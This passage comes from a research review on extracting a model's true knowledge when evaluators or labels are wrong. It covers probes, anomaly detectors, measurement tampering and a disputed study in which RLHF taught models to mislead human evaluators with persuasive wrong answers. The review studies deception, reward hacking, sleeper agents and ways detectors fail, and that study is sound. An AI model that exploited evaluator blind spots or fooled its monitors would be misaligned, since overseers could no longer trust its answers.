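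How the final checkpoint is chosen also affects the result. Choosing the one that scores best against correct labels would tend to select the student before it learned the errors, making copying look rarer than it is in practice. Scoring against the flawed labels would instead favour a student that has learned the errors. Reporting the results throughout training avoids having to pick one checkpoint.

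The data used to adjust a model's confidence should also be correctly labelled and kept separate from the training data. Khan and Misri took theirs from the mislabelled training set. Their models trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points, but the model trained with 20% random label errors was underconfident by 12.3 points. If an experimenter treats stated confidence as evidence that a model knows an answer, a shift like this could hide that knowledge.

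## Testing elicitation methods where the labels were wrong

A model that has learned a planted error rule gives wrong answers on the mislabelled class, but it may still contain knowledge of the right ones. An elicitation method is a way to extract that knowledge, such as a prompt, further training or a probe. Researchers can test the method on items whose labels they know to be false. If it returns the false label, it has recovered the evaluator's mistake rather than the model's knowledge.

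### Scoring only where the truth and the label differ

Suppose an evaluator misjudges 100 of 1,000 programs, and an experimenter compares two probes.

| What the probe does | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Where the evaluator is right (900) | Where the evaluator is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the evaluator's verdict | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracks the truth, with random mistakes | 88% | 88% | 88% |

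The probe that repeats the evaluator's verdict scores better on average accuracy, although it is useless on the programs the evaluator misjudges, which are the ones where the evaluator needs help. Its accuracy rises as the evaluator makes fewer mistakes, and would be 98% with only 20 mistakes per 1,000 programs.

The experimenter should therefore score each method only on the items where the evaluator's label is wrong. On yes/no questions, the correct label for these items is the opposite of the evaluator's, so an AUROC of 0.2 against the truth is the same result as 0.8 against the evaluator's labels.

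AUROC requires both true and false items, and some blind spots contain only one kind. If an evaluator's only mistake is to accept faulty programs, every program in the disagreement set is faulty. Mallen and colleagues had this problem with questions about book authors and left those questions out of their comparison. One solution is to test whether, among the programs the evaluator accepted, the method ranks correct ones above faulty ones. These programs all received the same verdict, so a score based only on the verdict gets an AUROC of 0.5.

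### Quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built the main testbed for this kind of comparison. They fine-tuned models, which they called "quirky", to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name "Bob" appears. Bob's rules imitate plausible mistakes, so they often give the right answer.

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city |
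| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying text |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |
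| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the author's first name is right |
| Is this arithmetic result correct? (five datasets) | Yes if it is the correct result with its first digit raised by one |

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models. They ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the numbers in a sum or the population of a city. They classed the easiest quarter as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

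The most demanding test trained probes on Alice's easy questions, with correct labels, and applied them to Bob's hard questions. This imitates a situation where the model answers easy questions truthfully and people can check those answers, but they can't rely on the model's output or human judgement for hard questions. Other tests changed only the name or only the difficulty.

The best method was logistic regression, which fits a linear classifier to labels, applied to contrast pairs. A contrast pair is one question written twice, once with each possible answer attached. When trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, this method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUROC in that harder test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

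These percentages seem to include questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The floor of 0.53 is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels, and on disagreements alone that probe would score close to 0 if it had learned his rule well. The researchers scored the disagreements separately when they changed only the name. In that test, probes trained on Alice's prompts kept giving Alice's answers on Bob's prompts, although the model's output followed Bob.

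#### Middle layers and late layers

Because the model answers truthfully in Alice's prompts, a probe trained on them could track either the truth or the model's answer. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer.

The later layers still contained information about the truth. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.862 on the hard questions at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could therefore fail in a late layer even though that layer contained the information.

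Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without using labels from Bob's prompts. They measured how far each layer's AUROC rose above 0.5 on the kind of prompt used for training, then took the earliest layer with at least 95% of the largest rise. An experimenter can apply the same rule when the only trusted labels come from outside the blind spot.

The researchers also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts. These probes did not follow the model's output either, which suggests that the models represented both answers whichever name was in the prompt. So even when a probe finds the truth in a model's activations, the evaluator's mistaken answer may be there too.

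Recovery improved with more capable base models, but it also depended on how the models were trained. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the researchers updated all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Results from lightly modified models may therefore somewhat overstate recovery in models trained more extensively.

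#### Flagging unusual processing

An experimenter may only need a warning that an answer is unreliable. Mallen and colleagues used anomaly detection to provide one. They recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitted a normal distribution to them. For each new question, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its scores lie from the average while allowing for how the scores usually vary together.

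The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Results were almost perfect on most datasets but weaker for capitals, science questions and authors, where the models behaved similarly under both names.

However, every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by flagging any example without that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for truthful characters and 16 for characters who follow the faulty rule, and by testing the detectors on names that were not in the detectors' training data. For Mistral 7B, detection became worse or stayed about the same on every dataset except modular addition, and on many it became much worse.

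With the new names, a detector based on the same distance measure averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection usually worked well on arithmetic but was inconsistent elsewhere. On the city population questions, all the detectors together averaged 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. Some of Llama's low scores came from models that had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect.

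Johnston and colleagues also separately scored the questions on which the two groups agree and those on which they differ. The distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on agreements and 0.79 on disagreements for Mistral, and 0.75 and 0.71 for Llama. A detector of false answers would do better on the disagreements, because Bob-like characters are as accurate as Alice-like ones on the agreements. These detectors seem to respond to how the model is answering, so an alarm may mean that the model is using the faulty rule, though the particular answer could still be right.

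### Probes that train only on truthful answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can fail badly when all its training examples are truthful. In its main experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until the model gave every rival in the test a false answer.

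At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, but a probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore does not mean that the model had lost or hidden the truth. At earlier layers, the probe trained only on ally prompts also reached 1.000, which fits the pattern in the quirky models.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* does not show how well this remedy would work elsewhere. The successful probe trained on about twice as many examples, and it needed correct labels for prompts on which the model lies. It may also have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. In another task, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, so the model had computed something. However,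 none of the models reliably deceived rivals on this task.

The same work tested a Llama model under 14 system prompts without changing its weights. When the experimenter trained a new probe for each prompt, the AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The AUROC of a single probe, trained under another prompt and kept fixed, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. An experimenter who compares checkpoints by training a new probe after each stage of flawed training could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model's knowledge. Reporting a fixed probe's results alongside those of the new probes makes this mistake easier to notice.

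*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a related benchmark using three families of models that have learned to keep secrets. It measures how often an auditor can uncover a secret from a model's outputs or internal activations. These models conceal information on purpose, so a method that works on them could still fail on a model that has learned an evaluator's mistakes.

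### Training on the wrong labels themselves

The main quirky-model tests train probes on correct answers in one setting and measure whether they still work in another. The training data doesn't include Bob's labels, so these tests don't measure how wrong training labels affect a probe.

Fine-tuning also favored keeping the truth available in the quirky models, because they had to give correct answers to hard questions whenever Alice appeared. A model trained on a mistaken evaluator's verdicts isn't trained to give correct answers to the questions the evaluator gets wrong.

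The probe that set the floor did train on Bob's labels, so it gives some idea of how wrong labels affect a probe. On hard questions, its AUROC against the truth was 0.37 for subtraction and 0.26 for squaring, which means it had learned to score many false answers above true ones.

Mallen and colleagues suggest a more natural follow-up, in which a model trains on something like human preferences and nothing in the prompt shows whether a label is reliable. The experimenter would then look for outputs that reproduce a labelling error. With the planted errors from the previous section, such an experiment could run as follows:

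1. Train a model on 10,000 programs after swapping the labels on all 1,500 long ones. Leave out any name or note that would identify the wrong labels.
2. Check that the model now misjudges new long programs that it judged correctly before training.
3. Fit one probe to the trained model's activations using checked labels on short programs only. Fit another using the flawed labels on all programs, and a third using checked labels on all programs.
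4. Score all three on new long programs, where the flawed label is always the opposite of the truth.

Suppose a probe scores 0.90 when trained on checked labels for all programs, 0.75 when trained on short programs, and 0.15 when trained on flawed labels. Then the model's knowledge survived training, and trusted labels from outside the blind spot recover much of it. The probe trained on flawed labels learned the evaluator's mistakes. If even the probe trained on checked labels for all programs scored about 0.5, the knowledge might be gone, or it might exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

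A simple reversal of the evaluator's verdict would not easily explain a high score for the probe with checked labels everywhere, because the truth matches the verdict on short programs and contradicts it on long ones. A linear probe can't reproduce that pattern from the verdict and length alone, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out for the equivalent labels in its own game. The probe might still learn to judge programs from their text, so the experimenter also needs the text-only classifier described earlier.

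### Measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues came closer to this design by training models to predict measurements that are sometimes wrong. In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. The researchers wrote or generated the examples themselves and did not train a model to tamper.

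| Dataset | What the method must determine | Measurements | Why they can all be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a vault after a short Python program has run | The vault's reported shine, hardness and contents | The program adds decoys or rewrites the functions that report on the vault |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will really reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank and its records | The AI plans to fool the auditor |
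| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text contains features those edits would add | Other edits add similar features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Test results | The tests miss the fault |

Each dataset has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they may not. An elicitation method can use the measurements in both sets but never the truth in the untrusted set. The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. In 2,000 of the untrusted examples, or 8% of all training examples, every measurement indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. The researchers called these fake positives.

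Each method's score is how often it ranked a real positive above a fake one. All measurements are positive in both cases, so a method that only repeats them scores 0.5.

Most of their methods started from a model that had learned to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones, and trained a probe on its activations. The simplest trained the probe on only the trusted set. Another used examples where the measurements disagreed. If one measurement indicates that the diamond is there and another indicates that it isn't, someone may have tampered and only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a probe to tell these examples from trusted ones, hoping that it would also recognize successful tampering. A third method removed the direction in the activations that best reflected the overall measurement, and then trained a probe on the trusted set.

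On the diamond dataset, four methods did better than simple fine-tuning. Roger and colleagues describe the results as close to those of a probe trained on the truth in one part of the paper, but well short of them in another. On the stories, the search for signs of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. The probe trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to score fake positives higher than real ones.

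None of the new methods did better than simple fine-tuning on function correctness, the most realistic of the four datasets. This may be because the model was not accurate enough at predicting individual test results, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the measurements in the diamond dataset. The programs also contain no failed attempts at tampering. When a faulty program passes because its tests are weak, there is no tampering for a method to detect. Most evaluator errors probably don't involve tampering either.

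### Contrast-consistent search

The methods so far need labels that someone trusts, and a trusted set may not cover the blind spot. Contrast-consistent search tries to avoid labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it on the idea that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each question as a contrast pair, such as "Is this program correct? Yes" and "Is this program correct? No".
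2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and adjust them to remove the average difference between ending in "Yes" and ending in "No".
3. Use a linear probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, p₊ for the "Yes" version being true and p₋ for the "No" version.
4. Adjust the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

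The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, so the probe can't minimize the loss by giving 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Now suppose that a program is faulty but the evaluator would call it correct. A probe that tracks the truth gives p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, while one that tracks the evaluator's belief gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0. Both probes have a loss of 0, because the loss measures only confidence and consistency, and the evaluator's belief about the program is wrong but consistent across the statement and its negation.

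Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this holds for any yes/no property of the questions, however irrelevant. For example, a probe that reported whether a program had an even number of lines could also reach the minimum loss. They also proved that, under a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss as the first. These theorems don't predict which probe training will find, which depends on which features stand out in the activations and on where training starts.

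The method also doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Researchers usually settle this with some labelled examples. Labels from a mostly accurate evaluator would often be good enough for this, but they can't correct a probe that follows the evaluator's mistakes.

#### Finding a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the method finds in practice. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly.

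In a more realistic version, each prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and stated her opinion of the review. Her opinion was random, unlike that of the truthful Alice of the quirky models. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's actual sentiment poorly.

The researchers mention a simpler explanation for this result, which is that the probe may only have detected whether two words matched. Alice's opinion and the answer at the end of the prompt each use "positive" or "negative". In a model with more instruction training, the effect became clear only when the opinion was repeated emphatically.

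The next experiment comes closer to an evaluator with a blind spot. Alice sorted texts by topic, always giving wrong answers about companies and correct answers about everything else. The prompt showed examples of this habit but, unlike before, did not state Alice's answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The rest gave the right answers, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the method worked or that it failed.

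Two simpler unsupervised methods were accurate in this experiment, although they had failed when the prompt stated Alice's opinion. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments.

#### Adding the hard questions to training

Mallen and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search on the quirky models, along with a simpler method that takes the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. When trained on Alice's easy questions, each method recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. Both methods rarely followed the model's false output, but they were less accurate overall than supervised probes.

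Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can train on questions nobody can label. When the researchers trained them on all the questions, including Bob's, the recovered share fell to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the simpler method. The share fell even though they used Alice's correct labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true". One plausible reason is that Bob's prompts gave the methods other consistent features to find.

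Recovery also fell when the researchers trained and tested Mistral 7B on prompts worded in many different styles. With contrast-consistent search it fell from 67% to about zero, while with the best supervised method it fell only from 87% to 83%. When every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, recovery with contrast-consistent search rose back to 52%.

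### Features that stand out more than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such failures also affect newer methods and more realistic data. Their methods included prompting without examples and prompting with examples the model had labelled itself over several rounds. They also tested unsupervised probes and a probe trained on easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

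In their main experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution shifted most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense shifted most by less than 2.

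The professor was right about half the time, so the effect can be larger than these averages suggest. If a method's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, for example, it might now be right on 95% of the problems where the professor is right and 45% of those where the professor is wrong. Only the score on the second group shows how often the method is right despite a mistaken opinion.

Other tests used features already in the data. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning. They also tended to detect toxic comments even when the prompt asked about sexually explicit ones.

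*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes dealing with distracting features by grouping similar contrast pairs and adjusting the activations separately within each group. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable improvement.

In these tests, the prompt contained the distracting feature. A model that has learned its evaluator's mistakes has to predict the evaluator's opinion, and that prediction may stand out less in its activations than an opinion stated in the prompt. In this respect, the professor experiment may be harder than a test on a mislabelled subset.

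#### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Methods that work on balanced test sets may also fail when one kind of example is rare. Canavan and colleagues asked models to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. A blind spot that covers a small share of the training data could cause similar problems.

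The researchers also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics answers and intermediate scores to the political judgements. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% means that the method treated both kinds of question alike. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics answers well. A confident score is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the correct answer, or even that one exists.

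Combining methods helped in some cases. One approach trained a probe on both labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. Another added up the scores of many unsupervised probes, sometimes giving more weight to those that did well on the easy examples. Some of these combinations gave answers about politicians' statements that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning, which no other method did, but none performed reliably across the other datasets.

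## Running the test with human evaluators

Most experiments so far replaced human evaluators with a written rule or a weaker model. That makes the evaluator's mistakes easy to record, but it leaves open whether models learn the mistakes that people make. In the best-known attempt to find out, Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitate human judgement and paid people to judge answers from before and after training. A later review found serious faults in part of the training, so the results are weaker evidence than they first seemed.

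### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

One task used questions about the long stories in QuALITY. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests.

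Both models had 7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate example answers, which produced the "initial model", and then went through reinforcement learning. There were three training runs, each with its own reward:

- **Task-specific reward, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate.
- **General reward, for QuALITY.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users say which of two responses they prefer.
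- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

No large collection of human verdicts on programs existed, so Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on a weakness they had observed in their subjects, who usually ran only a few easy tests. They ranked a test as easier if more of the initial model's programs passed it.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged both models on 250 questions from each dataset, without knowing which model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each answer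 was correct on a five-step scale, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

### Approval rose but accuracy did not

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted (false positives) | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
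| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

Carelessness does not explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on both models' arguments. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the initial model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The rise in individual error rates was clear for QuALITY (p = 0.003 with either reward) but only just significant for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

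Evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. The initial model sometimes undermined its own argument, in one case defending option A at first and option B by the end. The trained models argued consistently for one side and supported it with invented or selectively chosen evidence that evaluators found more convincing.

In one programming problem, a clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. The initial model's program accessed earlier customers without checking that there were any, and an evaluator spotted the suspicious line at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

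Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than they had with the flawed rewards. This is evidence that the flawed rewards caused the effect, but the QuALITY control has a weakness. The true reward depended only on the chosen option, so nothing encouraged the model to write good arguments. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "not sure", which counted as disapproval. False positives could therefore have stayed low because the model argued badly.

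### More convincing errors and relocated errors

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, since otherwise the rate could change just because the models failed on different questions. But the rates therefore show only that wrong answers became more convincing, not whether training moved the model's errors towards questions that people judge badly.

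Either change can produce the same overall result. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs before training and 100 after. Evaluators usually catch programs that fail on simple inputs but miss most programs that fail only on large inputs.

| Invented example | Fail on simple inputs | Fail only on large inputs | Accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 programs, 10% accepted | 30 programs, 80% accepted | 31 |
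| After, if errors move | 30 programs, 10% accepted | 70 programs, 80% accepted | 59 |
| After, if errors become more convincing | 70 programs, 50% accepted | 30 programs, 80% accepted | 59 |

If the model's errors move, they follow the evaluator's blind spot more closely than before. If they only become more convincing, the model makes the same kinds of mistake but presents them better, for example in code too tangled to check by reading.

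Each QuALITY question in this design has only two options, so two models that both get it wrong must have chosen the same answer and differ only in their arguments. Apart from chance, the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% must therefore come from the arguments.

The programming result is harder to interpret, because two wrong programs for the same problem can fail on different inputs. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. They also often passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first. This suggests that more of the trained model's wrong programs fail only on inputs people don't try, but the false positive rate also reflects the effect of less readable code. Running both sets of wrong programs on the full test suite and recording which tests each one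 fails would help separate the two effects.

The false positive rates are also based on fairly few questions. Of the 250 questions in each dataset, 200 were split evenly between those both models got right and those both got wrong, which leaves about 100 that both got wrong. If each answer received one independent verdict, a rise of 18 or 24 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

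### A probe that failed on the trained model

Higher approval of wrong answers does not show that the model knew they were wrong. Wen and colleagues tested a probe for detecting misleading programs, not for measuring what the model knew.

Earlier research had used the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers recorded the model's activations for a short exchange asking whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" gave them a direction for scoring programs. The scores separated flawed programs from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

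Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and tried many settings and layers. Even the best version did little better than chance on programs from the model they had trained. They concluded that a detector that works on deliberately planted deception may not work on misleading behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

This is a useful warning about testbeds, but it doesn't show that the model was unaware of its faults. The sleeper agent wrote flawed programs only when a trigger was present, so a probe could succeed by detecting the switch in behaviour, without detecting anything about the program. A model trained on the two-test reward has no such switch. The original method also learned from a question about helpfulness, not from examples of correct and faulty programs. Probes trained on programs, like those of Ribeiro and colleagues, would better test what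 this model knew.

### What the 2026 review found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and re-ran one of its three training runs, QuALITY with the general reward. Using roughly the original setup, they again found that reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, as the answer to about 98% of questions. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

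The cause seemed to be missing text. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut the input to about 482. Llama 2, the model used for this task, can read up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. They report that GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but with the full text it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly.

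The reward models had even less information, because they scored each argument without seeing any of the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but they could not check a quotation or a fact. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on examples that did not include the story.

The programming run had a milder version of the same problem. The code limited both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens, which truncated roughly 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest this may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

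The missing text is a serious problem for a test of misreports. A model that has not seen the relevant part of a story usually can't know the answer, so its wrong answer is a guess accompanied by a persuasive argument. In the run that Chandna and colleagues examined, the original model's accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, at about 52% before training and 50% after. The QuALITY results may still show that people accept bad arguments more often after training, but they are not evidence that the model hid what it knew.

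#### The re-run with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

1. The model and the reward model both received the full story.
2. Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which could not take such long inputs.
3. The model reasoned before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and a new prompt for the reward model marked which quotations really appeared in the story.

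Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. This was the opposite of the original result, even though the training used the same general kind of reward.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even without that information.

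This makes one of the review's conclusions too strong. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, yet in their comparison the pattern disappeared while that information was still missing. Unless the difference was chance, the new model or the new prompts must have contributed, and the team did not test those two changes separately. The original fall was also small, at 1.8 points. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance might still win more approval for wrong answers, and finding out would require human evaluators.

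The re-run included no human evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain models with the task-specific or programming rewards. Each run took about three days on eight specialised processors, and the team could do only one run at a time. Their results therefore cast the most doubt on the QuALITY findings, and weaken the programming findings without overturning them.

The study's critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and point out that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. But they object that the study provides little evidence of how strongly the incentive acts when developers train on paid annotators' judgements in a standard way.

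#### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside one version of the review. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had intended the reward models to be flawed, but had not intended the model to deceive people. They said they had not prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They defended the shortened inputs as common in popular training software, and said that leaving out the story simulated people who have no time to check a long text. They accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended, but stood by their claim.

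The reply is somewhat persuasive, since real evaluators often judge without checking the source. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper did not mention these choices and described its training as standard. They add that judges in the debate research cited as a precedent had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study had access to the story for three minutes, so the reward models were a poor approximation of them. The programming reward was a much better approximation because it was based on observing how people tested programs.

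### Later studies

Most later research related to this question does not measure whether people accept more of a model's errors after training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which comes fairly close, compared a model before and after training on human feedback and found that the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and vague wording, also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. These results do not show that any particular false claim became harder to catch.

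Other studies measure how persuasive models can be when researchers try to make them persuasive. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which extra training, including with a reward model, made language models more persuasive. Prompting the models to include many facts and pieces of evidence made them 27% more convincing than basic prompts did. These results make it plausible that training could teach a model to defend wrong answers well, but in the trial the researchers chose the deception, and the persuasion experiments did not test whether evaluators' flawed verdicts had taught the models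 to persuade.

Researchers have paid less attention to where models make errors. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) found that newer models, which had more training on instructions and human feedback, avoided questions less often than early models and gave more plausible but wrong answers, including on difficult questions where human supervisors often overlook errors. Even on easy questions, there was no range where the models either made no errors or made only errors that people could spot. But the comparison covered whole families of models that differed in size as well as training, so it can't show that human verdicts changed where the models made errors.

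#### Experiments without human evaluators

Studies that use software or language models as evaluators can separate the two effects more easily. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Training shifted the model towards wrong answers that passed, so the share of answers the checker accepted rose while the share that were correct fell. Persuasion played no part, because the checker always gave the same verdict on the same answer. The result depended on which of three starting conditions was used. Correctness fell throughout in one, fell only later in another, and kept rising along with acceptance in the third.

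Language models that act as judges can show the same divergence. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which training a model on a judge's verdicts led the judge to pass more of its answers to school mathematics problems, while the model's accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families also accepted the errors, so the errors were not specific to one judge.

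*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also looked for signs that models had learned their judges' particular weaknesses. If models had exploited weak judges' poor arithmetic, those trained against weak judges should have made more arithmetic slips. They did not make more; samples of 40 contained 10, 12 and 9 slips for three judges in order of increasing size. The samples are small, but a rising pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that errors have shifted toward a particular judge's weaknesses.

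None of these experiments can replace one with human evaluators. Even research on making solutions easier to check doesn't always include one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to rewrite another's solutions in a checkable form, but leaves human evaluation studies to future work.

### Designing a better test with people

Before training, someone should first read a random sample of the exact inputs that the model, the reward model and the evaluators each receive, after any shortening, and try to answer the questions from them. Accuracy near guessing, or one letter chosen in 88.5% of answers, may mean that the inputs are missing something. A reward model meant to represent hurried people should receive the same material they do. Its verdicts should be compared with theirs on answers from before and after training, because a reward model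 can match people well at first and diverge from them once a model has learned to exploit it.

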